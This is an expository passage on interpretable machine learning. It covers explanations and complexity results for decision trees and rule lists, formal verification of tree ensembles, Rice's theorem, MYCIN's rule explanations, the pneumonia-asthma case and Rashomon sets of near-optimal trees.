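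The percentages in these experiments describe explanations produced by a fixed procedure, not by human readers. A careful person might notice some of the redundant tests and drop them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conjecture, but have not proved, that no fixed procedure for working by hand can avoid redundancy in every rule list. A redundant explanation is still correct, because its conditions do guarantee the output, but it would be a mistake to assume that every condition was needed.

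### What it takes to find a reason

A computer can remove the redundancy from a tree's path quickly. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives an algorithm that finds a sufficient reason in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. A simple method of this kind starts by listing the leaves with a different output and noting which of the input's values rule out each one. The tic-tac-toe tree has three leaves that output 0. For the input (0,0,1,0,1):

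- x₃ = 1 rules out the leaf that requires x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0.
- x₅ = 1 rules out the leaf that requires x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 and x₅ = 0.
- x₂ = 0 and x₅ = 1 each rule out the leaf that requires x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₄ = 0 and x₅ = 0.

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it rules out all of these leaves. The method starts with the features on the path and tries dropping each in turn, keeping a feature only if the set would be insufficient without it. This removes features 1, 2 and 4 and leaves 3 and 5. One pass is enough, because a feature needed in a larger set is still needed after other features are dropped.

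The same list gives the contrastive explanations. Reaching one of the three leaves requires changing every feature that rules out that leaf, so the candidates are {3}, {5} and {2, 5}. {2, 5} is not minimal because it contains {5}, so the contrastive explanations are {3} and {5}.

Rule lists are harder to analyse. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether some change to an input would alter a rule list's output. A computer can therefore quickly check whether a proposed change alters the output, but no known method can quickly find such a change, or show that none exists, for every list.

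*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) proves that finding even one sufficient reason for a rule list's output is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The proof turns one of these problems, satisfiability, into a rule list. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a set of conditions, such as "p or q or not r". In a simplified version of the proof, each condition becomes a rule that outputs 0 when the condition fails, so the example becomes "if p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, output 0". A default at the end outputs 1. An input that breaks a condition gets 0, and changing the output to 1 requires an input that meets every condition. A quick method for finding a sufficient reason in any rule list would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

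Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used results of this kind to compare whole classes of model. They reasoned that a class is more interpretable if a computer can answer questions about its outputs more easily. For models with yes-or-no features, they found:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
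| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get the output 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is the complement of an NP-complete one, so a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

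Neural networks are the hardest class for every question, although counting is equally hard for linear models. Counting is easier for trees, while finding the shortest sufficient reason is easier for linear models. In a linear model, a computer can find that reason by ranking the features by how strongly they push towards the output, then taking them from the top until they guarantee it. In a tree, a computer can easily find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features, but finding the one with the fewest features is NP-complete.

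Defenders of readable models can use this comparison to reply that even if people can't extract a reason by eye, a computer can extract one and guarantee that it is correct. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept this as a good argument for such models. It also holds for rule lists in practice, since their program checked each explanation for redundancy in a small fraction of a second, despite the theoretical difficulty.

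However, some models that people cannot easily read have the same advantage. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) lists naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separate probabilities for each feature, among the models whose sufficient reasons a computer can find in polynomial time. It also reports that finding such reasons for random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, is hard in theory but manageable in practice, as it is for rule lists. For some other families of model, existing algorithms are too slow at large scale. How easy a model is to explain in this way therefore depends on its logical structure, which only partly overlaps with its readability.

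Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude from the hardness results that it is unrealistic to expect people to work out how to change a rule list's output. That is a fair conclusion for long lists, but NP-completeness describes how the work can grow with size, and a person can check every case of the three-rule arrest list. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) makes a similar point about algorithms. Many of these problems are intractable in general but can become manageable when the explanation is short or the model is limited, for example in its number of rules.

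Even a fast algorithm might find a reason that is too long for a person to use. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) therefore examines whether every output of a model has both a short sufficient reason and a short contrastive explanation. Among the commonly used models, only trees with a small fixed limit on depth meet this standard. If no path has more than six tests, six features are always enough to guarantee the output, and changing at most six is enough to reach a leaf with a different output. In rule lists, linear models, random forests and neural networks, explanations may grow longer in proportion to the number of features.

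### Whether the shortest reason is the one a person needs

Much of this research assumes that shorter reasons are better. Barceló and colleagues argue that a sufficient reason with fewer features is more informative, which is true in the sense that it covers more inputs. The five values on the tic-tac-toe path describe one input out of 32, while x₃ = 1 and x₅ = 1 describe eight. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev expect people to relate far better to the two-feature rule, and Izza and colleagues warn that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. Both claims are plausible, but their experiments measured explanations without testing them on people.

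Several sufficient reasons often have the same length, so length alone can't single one out. For the tic-tac-toe input (0,1,1,1,1), where X holds all four corners, there are four of equal length: {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. Each includes one corner from each diagonal. The tree's path for this input tests only features 1, 2 and 4, so Izza and colleagues prefer {2, 4} and write that {3, 5} "offers little insight" into the outputs on that path. Their preference depends on how the tree reached its output as well as on what was sufficient. Their worked example also omits {2, 5} and {3, 4}, which suggests that even specialists can overlook reasons in a tree with seven tests.

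A list of features can also be too specific about their values. By the strict definition, the explanation for the reoffending tree's prediction about a 25-year-old with two priors is that the person is exactly 25 and has exactly two priors. Izza and colleagues point out that the path supports a wider statement about the same two features, which covers anyone aged 25 or under with two or three priors. They add that having more than three priors would lead to the same prediction, although the path does not show this.

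Which explanation someone needs also depends on what they want to do. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper. The author might learn that the software rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, which is a sufficient reason for the rejection. Or the author might learn that the software would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas, which is more useful for revising it.

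Even then, the smallest change may be poor advice. The loan tree described earlier refuses an applicant who earns $60,000, has made one late payment and owes half of their income, because the debt is above 40%. Paying off some of the debt would change the result, but so would making two more late payments, because the tree would then test income instead of debt. Both changes involve a single feature, so {debt} and {late payments} are equally short contrastive explanations. The second is useless to the applicant, but it shows the lender a fault in the tree that the applicant's own trace doesn't reveal.

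A short reason may mislead someone checking for discrimination. The shortest sufficient reason for the arrest prediction about the 19-year-old man is that he has five priors. If he saw only this, he would not learn that the list also uses sex, which appears in his longer reason, {age, sex}. An auditor needs to know whether a sensitive feature occurs in *any* sufficient reason for the output. Because the two families are linked, this is equivalent to whether it occurs in any contrastive explanation. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) notes that checking this is computationally hard in general, although efficient methods exist for some kinds of model.

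## What can be established about every possible input

A lender who reads a decision tree for loans may conclude that it will never approve a badly indebted applicant. This is a claim about every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the lender's records, so tracing a few examples cannot establish it. A computer can check such a claim completely and quickly for a single tree. Checking is harder for rule lists and groups of trees, and no method works for every program.

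### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of the input space, because every test on its path limits one feature, for example to incomes above $50,000. These boxes never overlap, and together they cover every input, so checking all the boxes checks all the inputs, even if the number of inputs is infinite. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) relies on this property.

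Suppose that a certain output must never occur in some forbidden region, which is also a box. The check has four steps:

1. For each leaf, record the range of values that its path allows for each feature.
2. Skip the leaf if its output is acceptable.
3. Otherwise, compare the leaf's ranges with those of the forbidden region. If they overlap for every feature, any input in the overlap is a counterexample.
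4. If no leaf yields a counterexample, the tree never gives that output in the region.

The loan tree from the first chapter has four leaves:

| Leaf | Late payments | Income | Debt (share of income) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 2 | above $50,000 | any | approve |
| 2 | more than 2 | $50,000 or less | any | refuse |
| 3 | 2 or fewer | any | above 40% | refuse |
| 4 | 2 or fewer | any | 40% or less | approve |

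Suppose the lender wants the tree never to approve anyone who owes more than 60% of their income. Only leaves 1 and 4 approve anyone. Leaf 4 requires debt of 40% of income or less, so it never approves such an applicant. Leaf 1 puts no limit on debt, so the tree fails the lender's requirement. For example, it approves an applicant with three late payments, an income of $60,000 and debts of 70% of that income.

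However, the tree never approves anyone with more than two late payments and an income below $30,000. Leaf 1 requires a higher income, and leaf 4 requires fewer late payments.

With L leaves and n features, the check takes at most L × n comparisons of ranges. A balanced tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves, so ten levels and 30 features mean about 31,000 comparisons, which a computer can do easily but are far too many for a person. Some counterexamples may be impossible in practice, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of employment. An analyst can exclude these cases, but the guarantee then holds only if they really are impossible.

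### Comparing two inputs

Other claims concern pairs of inputs. One is that a tiny change in an input never changes the output. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define this robustness for a function f and a margin ε as

f(x) = f(x + δ) for every input x and every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.

The loan tree fails this test however small the margin is. It refuses an applicant with three late payments and an income of $50,000, but approves the same applicant with one more cent of income. Being able to see the threshold does not make the output more stable. The bin program has the same weakness, because a rounding error of less than a trillionth can make it reject a bin that fits.

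Any classifier, readable or not, that gives more than one answer over a continuous range of inputs must have a boundary where its answer changes. It is more useful to know whether a particular applicant is close to such a boundary. For a decision tree, a computer can check this by drawing a small box around the applicant's input values and testing whether the box overlaps any leaf with a different output.

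Another claim about pairs is that a feature, such as sex, never affects any output. If the feature does not appear in the model's text, the claim is certainly true, although other features may still be correlated with it. If the feature does appear, the claim may still be true, because a tree can test the feature and give the same output either way.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a computer can determine whether a feature ever affects a tree's output by comparing pairs of leaves. It looks for two leaves with different outputs that could be reached by two inputs differing only in that feature. In the loan tree, leaves 1 and 3 form such a pair for late payments. An applicant with an income of $60,000 and debts of 50% is refused with one late payment but approved with three. A tree with 1,024 leaves has about 524,000 pairs, which a computer can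 still manage.

The same researchers prove that every model has exactly one minimal set of features that is sufficient for all inputs, meaning that any two inputs that agree on those features get the same output. This set contains exactly the features that matter to at least one input, but a single output can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons. As a result, finding the smallest set for a whole tree takes polynomial time, even though finding the shortest reason for one of the tree's outputs is NP-complete.

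For linear models the order is reversed. The shortest reason for one output is easy to find, but checking whether a feature ever matters is coNP-complete. Suppose a scoring system adds 12, 19, 27 and 34 points for four yes-or-no features and one point for a fifth, and refuses anyone with 54 points or more. The fifth feature matters only if some of the others add up to exactly 53. Here 19 and 34 do, but no single weight shows this. Computers can solve this problem quickly when the points are small whole numbers, so the hardness result matters mainly for weights with many digits.

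### Rule lists

If C₁, C₂ and so on are the conditions in a rule list, rule j applies only to the inputs that satisfy

Cⱼ and not C₁ and not C₂ … and not Cⱼ₋₁.

The inputs that reach a rule need not form a box, because earlier rules may have cut pieces out of the box set by the rule's own condition. A formula can describe these inputs by combining that condition with the negation of every earlier one. Each condition requires several tests to hold together, so its negation is true when at least one of them fails. To check whether the rule can produce a bad output in a forbidden region, a computer adds the region's limits to the formula and looks for an input that satisfies everything. This is a satisfiability problem, like the one that makes it NP-complete to decide whether a rule list's output can change.

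For example, someone might believe that the arrest list predicts arrest for everyone aged 18 to 23 with two prior offences. Only the last line predicts no arrest, so a counterexample would be a person in this group who:

- is not a man aged 18 to 20;
- is not aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors;
- does not have more than three priors.

The person has two priors, so the second condition means they must be under 21. The first condition then means they must be a woman. A woman of 20 with two priors is therefore a counterexample. A program called a SAT solver works in much the same way, following the consequences of each choice and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. It either finds a counterexample or proves there is none. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the list.

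### Rules that conflict outside the data

The rules in a decision set can agree on every past case and still conflict on a new one. Suppose one rule approves anyone who earns more than $80,000, and another refuses anyone whose debts exceed 60% of their income. If nobody in the training data met both conditions, a learning algorithm that checked only those data would find no conflict. A later applicant who met both would be approved by one rule and refused by the other.

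A computer can easily find conflicts between rules by checking the rules themselves instead of the data. Each rule's condition describes a box of possible inputs, and two rules can conflict only if their boxes overlap and their outputs differ. A set of 100 rules has only 4,950 pairs to compare.

Gaps, which are inputs that no rule covers, are harder to find. Such an input must fail at least one test in every rule, and finding one is again a satisfiability problem. A default rule fills any gaps but does not resolve conflicts. Some learning methods guarantee that rules never conflict, but *No silver bullet* reports no known method that also guarantees an output for every input.

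### Why many readable trees are hard to check together

An *ensemble*, such as a random forest, combines the outputs of several models. A person may be able to read each tree in a forest, but the forest's possible outputs depend on which leaves a single input can reach at the same time. A forest of 25 trees with four leaves each has 4²⁵ combinations of leaves, more than a quadrillion.

In a tree ensemble, many combinations of leaves are impossible. For example, no input can reach both a leaf that requires an income above $50,000 and one that requires an income below $30,000. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a method that finds the possible combinations by treating each leaf as a point in a graph and linking two leaves from different trees if some input can reach both. An input can reach a given set of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when every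 pair of them is linked. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) instead turns each path through a tree into an if-then statement and combines these statements with the property to be checked, so that a solver can search for a violation.

Neither approach avoids the underlying difficulty, because a forest of tiny trees can encode any satisfiability problem. For m conditions such as "p or q or not r", the forest has one three-test tree per condition, which outputs 1 if the condition holds, and m − 1 trees that always output 0. The forest goes with the majority of its 2m − 1 trees, so it outputs 1 exactly when all m conditions hold. A fast way to tell whether any such forest can output 1 would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

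Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, prove that several kinds of explanation remain hard to compute for ensembles even when every component is below a fixed size, because the difficulty comes from combining the models. Reducing the number of trees does help, since k trees of L leaves each have at most Lᵏ combinations of leaves. With 1,000 leaves per tree, that limit is a million for two trees and 10³⁰ for ten. For any fixed number of trees, most of the questions they studied can be answered in polynomial time. But ensembles of linear models are hard to explain even with two members.

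They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This makes computation easier but may not help human readers. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people followed trees less accurately when the path took more operations.

Despite these results, tools can verify some ensembles in practice. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found their tool practical for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20 when the data had few features. An exact answer may also be unnecessary. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents a program that keeps narrowing the gap between an upper and a lower bound on an ensemble's output. If a risk score must never exceed 0.9, an upper bound of 0.85 on its highest value proves that it never does, and a lower bound of 0.92 proves that it can. If 0.9 still lies between the two bounds when time runs out, neither is proved.

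### Programs and Rice's theorem

Trees and rule lists always finish, but a program with loops may run forever. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem concerns what programs do, not how they are written, so an algorithm can still easily check whether a program's text contains the word `if`.

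The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that reads another program's text, predicts whether that program finishes when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this program would finish if and only if it did not finish, which is a contradiction.

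Now suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a loan program can ever approve a minor. Take any program `h` and any input `w`, and write:

```python
def decide(applicant):
    h(w)
    return "approve"
```

This program runs `h(w)`, ignores the result, and then approves everyone, including minors. It reaches the last line only if `h` finishes on `w`. An algorithm that could always tell whether `decide` ever approves a minor could therefore also tell whether `h` finishes on `w`, and Turing showed that no algorithm can always do this. The same construction works for other properties. If a program that never finishes lacks the property, the last line calls a program that has it, and vice versa.

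Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. For example, a program whose only line returns "refuse" clearly never approves a minor. A checking tool can also avoid wrong answers by sometimes reporting "unknown".

Even so, a particular program can be easy to read and very hard to prove anything about. This one takes a positive whole number:

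```python
def collatz(n):
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
    return "done"
```

The Collatz rule halves even numbers, and it triples odd numbers and adds one. Applied repeatedly from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The *Collatz conjecture* states that repeating the rule reaches 1 from every positive whole number, but nobody has proved this. Angeltveit (2026) writes in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture for all n<2^N* that a proof seems "out of reach with current techniques".

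*Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (Barina, 2025) reports that the conjecture holds for every number up to 2⁷¹, about 2.4 × 10²¹. *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers* (Elsenhans, 2025) gives an algorithm that can test a single number with up to ten billion digits on an ordinary computer. But no finite number of tests can rule out a larger starting number for which the loop never ends. A reader can therefore understand every line of this program and work out any step by hand without knowing whether it always finishes.

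### What bounds and proofs restore

Programmers can guarantee that a loop finishes by limiting its number of rounds. If the Collatz program had to stop after 1,000 rounds and return "gave up", it would always finish. It would return "gave up" for 2¹⁰⁰¹, for example, which takes 1,001 halvings to reach 1. Adding the limit does not settle whether the original program always finishes.

A *model checker* searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated requirement. If it finds one, it can show the steps that led there. The number of states grows quickly with the number of variables, and 32 yes-or-no variables have more than four billion combinations. Some model checkers therefore follow loops only up to a chosen number of rounds, so they miss any failure that first occurs later.

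A mathematical proof can cover any number of rounds of a loop. For instance, we can prove that the bin program never chooses a bin that is too small. Before the loop starts, it has chosen no bin. In each round, it either keeps its current choice or switches to a bin where `left` is at least zero, so the item fits. The claim therefore remains true after every round, however many bins there are. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm arguments like this.

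The proof shows only that the program never chooses a bin that is too small. It does not show that the program packs items well, or at all, since a program that returned `None` for every item would also meet this condition. The proof also assumes that all sizes are ordinary numbers. Python has a value called "not a number" for undefined results, and testing whether it is less than another number always gives false. If a faulty sensor reports this value as the free space in the first bin, the program chooses that bin for every item.

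Engineers also have to choose the right claims to prove. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani check that small changes to the input don't alter the output and that outputs stay within a plausible range, but they warn that these two properties are generally not enough for safety. Safety engineers usually need richer requirements, which are harder to state and to check by eye. In the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, people often approved specifications that still allowed the robots to lose. A plan could still fail even if a computer proved that it satisfied such a specification.

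## Why the model contains the rules it does

A computer can prove that the loan tree never approves anyone with more than two late payments and an income below $30,000. A reader can also find the reason for a refusal in the tree itself. But neither the proof nor the tree shows why the tree tests income at $50,000. To learn that, the reader has to ask whoever built the tree, or study the data and algorithm that produced it. Whether the test is sensible depends on facts about borrowers, such as whether people who earn more than $50,000 repay their loans more often.

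### What MYCIN's rules left out

People asking "why" may want any of these answers, as the builders of the early medical program MYCIN discovered. MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. It asked doctors questions about a patient and advised them on infections and antibiotics. If a doctor replied to a question with WHY, MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply.

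Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives an example in which a doctor types WHY three times after a question from MYCIN. The question is whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The first reply is that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The second is that this will help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids. The third is that a patient with bacterial meningitis who is taking corticosteroids may be infected with *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria.

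These replies describe the program's steps accurately, but a student wouldn't learn from them how steroids are linked to *E. coli*. Clancey explains that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

Clancey noticed such gaps when he built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students with MYCIN's rules. His plainest example is this rule:

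> If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline.

Anyone can apply a rule against giving tetracycline to children, but the rule doesn't include the reasons for it. Tetracycline, an antibiotic, collects in a child's growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this may still prescribe it if an infection might kill the child, and accept the stained teeth. Someone who has only the rule can't tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or kill the child, so they can't judge when to break the rule.

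Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar gap in one MYCIN rule, which recommends a pair of antibiotics for certain serious infections but omits that the drugs reinforce each other.

A rule's conditions can also look alike while doing different jobs. Rule 535 links alcoholism to two bacteria that cause meningitis, and it has five conditions:

| Condition | Its job |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | controls when MYCIN uses the rule |
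| Only circumstantial evidence is available | controls when MYCIN uses the rule |
| The meningitis is bacterial | controls when MYCIN uses the rule |
| The patient is over 17 | avoids asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | provides medical evidence |

The age condition is based on the assumption that children aren't alcoholics and has nothing to do with how the bacteria behave. But the rule cannot fire for anyone aged 17 or under, so an exact analysis would count age as a necessary part of the reason for its conclusion.

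The order of the conditions matters too. MYCIN checks them from top to bottom, so it establishes that the patient has meningitis before it determines whether the meningitis is bacterial. The rule's author chose that order but did not record the reason in the rule. MYCIN tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them, so a reader who sees it ask about alcohol before steroids might mistake the order of entry for medical judgement.

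Clancey and his colleagues needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to untangle them. Doctors who believed and followed a rule often could not explain why it was correct. A convincing explanation can also be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember a useful sign.

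Clancey (1993) looks back on this work in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues thought such an explanation objectively documented why a rule is correct. He came to see it as a rationale supplied afterwards, which helps readers interpret and improve the rule but does not prove it right.

### Recording the reasons while writing the program

In the early 1980s William Swartout tried to preserve the reasons for a program's rules. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes his system, XPLAIN, which writes an advisory program and records why it wrote each part. He tried it on a program that advised doctors about doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess.

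An earlier version of the program could translate its own code into English. When a patient had too much calcium in the blood, for example, it could report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but not why calcium mattered. The computer could run the code without the knowledge that the programmer had needed to write it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

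XPLAIN starts from general knowledge and works towards code:

1. A store of medical facts links causes to effects. Low potassium, high calcium and digitalis can each encourage other parts of the heart to take over setting its pace, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm.
2. A general principle applies to any drug. If some finding makes a drug's harmful effect more likely, patients with that finding should get less of the drug.
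3. XPLAIN searches the facts for findings that fit the principle. It finds low potassium and high calcium, and writes code that checks for each and reduces the dose.
4. It keeps a record that links each piece of code to the principle and facts behind it.

When a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN can use this record to explain the shared danger and the lower dose.

The explanation covers why the program would reduce the dose, but not why it would choose a particular amount. It also depends on the stored facts, so an error in them could produce both a faulty program and a justification that matches it. Swartout gives sample explanations but no test of whether doctors understood them better than the old ones.

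XPLAIN could justify its code because people had first written down the medical facts. An algorithm that learns rules from data usually starts without such facts, and it keeps a rule because the rule improves a score.

### The asthma rule

The asthma case that Lipton recounts shows how a rule can improve the score and still be dangerous. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give its history. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One learning program produced this rule:

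HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death reflected a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with a history of asthma often seek care sooner.

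Some invented figures show how treatment can reverse the pattern. Suppose that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they receive ordinary care, 6% die if they receive intensive care, and 11% of patients without asthma die. If hospitals send 90% of the asthma patients to intensive care, the death rate in the records is

P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.074.

A model that learned from these records would correctly predict a death rate of 7.4% for asthma patients, compared with 11% for other patients. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the death rate of asthma patients *without* intensive care, which is 20%. The prediction holds only while hospitals keep treating these patients as before.

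Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the fault, because the rule makes predictions about those records more accurate. People noticed the fault because they could read the rule and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A reader without medical knowledge could have understood the rule equally well and seen nothing wrong. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model in which cancer raises the predicted risk of death and asthma lowers it. The two terms have the same form, so a reader needs medical knowledge to see which one to distrust.

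The most accurate models in the 1990s study were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as leaving asthma patients out of the training data, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns a network might contain. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could easily correct the weight by hand.

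However, readers can find only the patterns that their model contains. Caruana and colleagues' later model, built with records of 14,199 patients from the original project, adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that the last two groups, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the program from the 1990s had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody could have spotted those patterns by reading it.

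Other oddities in the later model had different explanations. Its curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120. The researchers found no recorded rates in that range, apparently because the records listed normal rates as zero. The curve for age jumped at about 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might be due to changes in health insurance or activity at retirement. The second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients, or it might be an artefact of the model. The predicted risks are the same whichever explanation is right.

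Repairing the asthma rule also requires outside knowledge. An expert can delete it or change it so that asthma raises the risk. But the records mostly describe asthma patients who received intensive care, so it is hard to tell from them how large the increase should be. Collecting better data would mean changing some patients' care for an experiment, which is usually unethical. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading their curves as causal effects, because adding or removing one feature and retraining the model would change the curves for features correlated with it.

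### Other models that fit almost as well

A rule in a model may also have been chosen over another rule by a very small margin. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, make this idea exact for small trees. They score each tree t much as CORELS scored the arrest list, with a penalty λ for each leaf:

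Obj(t) = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves).

The *Rashomon set* contains every tree whose score is within a chosen margin ε of the score of a reference tree t*, which is usually the best one:

R(ε) = { t : Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(t*) }.

Take an invented set of 1,000 past borrowers:

| Late payments | Debt (share of income) | Borrowers | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
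| more than 2 | above 40% | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| more than 2 | 40% or less | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| 2 or fewer | above 40% | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| 2 or fewer | 40% or less | 500 | 50 | 450 |

One tree predicts default for anyone with more than two late payments, and misclassifies 158 borrowers. Another predicts default for anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and misclassifies 162. With λ at 0.01 and two leaves each, they score 0.178 and 0.182. If ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.187, so both trees are in the Rashomon set, and no other tree built from these two tests is.

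An algorithm that returns only the best tree would return the one about late payments. A tree with no tests would get 440 borrowers wrong, so a good tree has to test late payments or debt, but it could test either one. The returned tree therefore doesn't show that debt is irrelevant. If the records had lacked five of the 26 people who defaulted with many late payments and low debts, the algorithm would have returned the debt tree instead. The choice matters to borrowers because the trees disagree about 100 of them. Both features might also be signs of something that neither tree includes, such as losing a job.

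Real datasets can have far more alternatives. Xin and colleagues developed the first method that lists the complete Rashomon set of small trees for real data. On Monk2, a standard test dataset, they found about 10⁸ trees within 10% of the best score. On criminal records connected with COMPAS, they found about 10¹² trees within 15% of the best score, with λ set to 0.005. Older ways of generating varied trees, such as refitting a model to different parts of the data, found at most about 20,000 trees on Monk2, and most of the trees they produced were outside the Rashomon set.

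These counts depend on the margin and the penalty, and 15% is a fairly generous margin. If the best score were 0.34, it would admit trees scoring up to 0.39. The counts can also include trees that make the same predictions but run their tests in a different order. Even so, such a set is a tiny part of what a search has to consider. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that even large Rashomon sets make up only about 10⁻³⁷% of the possible models.

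CORELS can certify that no other list made from the same candidate conditions scores better than the rule list it learned from the Broward County records. But many other short lists probably predict arrests about as well, given the number of nearly optimal trees on the COMPAS data.

The list does about as well as COMPAS, which is good evidence that courts don't need a secret score to get predictions of that quality. This doesn't establish that COMPAS relies on the same features, or explain why people with more than three priors are more likely to be arrested again. They may commit more crimes, police may watch them more closely, or poverty may contribute to both their earlier and later arrests. The list is compatible with each explanation, but the policy implications differ. Sealing old records might reduce arrests if police were singling out people with a record, and do little if poverty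 were the cause.

### Choosing from the whole Rashomon set

Xin and colleagues see an opportunity in having many trees that are nearly as good as the best one, because people who know the subject can choose among them instead of accepting whichever tree the algorithm returns. A lender with independent evidence that debt causes defaults could use the debt tree, though it would make four extra errors per 1,000 borrowers. Heile and colleagues point out that once a program has listed these trees, it can easily search them for the fairest one or for those that fit a causal hypothesis.

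The full set also gives a better idea of which features are needed for good predictions. Researchers can measure how much each tree depends on a feature, for example by shuffling the feature's values and seeing how much the error rises, and then report the lowest and highest results across the set. For the invented borrowers, the lowest value is zero for both features, because one good tree ignores debt and the other ignores late payments. In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, Xin and colleagues found that how often someone went to bars was the most important feature in every good tree. In the COMPAS data, features based on prior offences were very important to some of the good trees.

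The set can also show how much a model's rules depend on the chosen measure of success. On one dataset, the best-scoring tree had no tests and gave everyone the same prediction. When Xin and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight regardless of their size, a tree with six leaves scored best.

But reading 10¹² trees at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, so experts have to look at a sample or tell a program what to search for. Yet Heile and colleagues recommend the approach especially for people who can't state all their goals in advance. An expert might still work in stages, looking at a few trees, noticing something objectionable and excluding every tree that has it.

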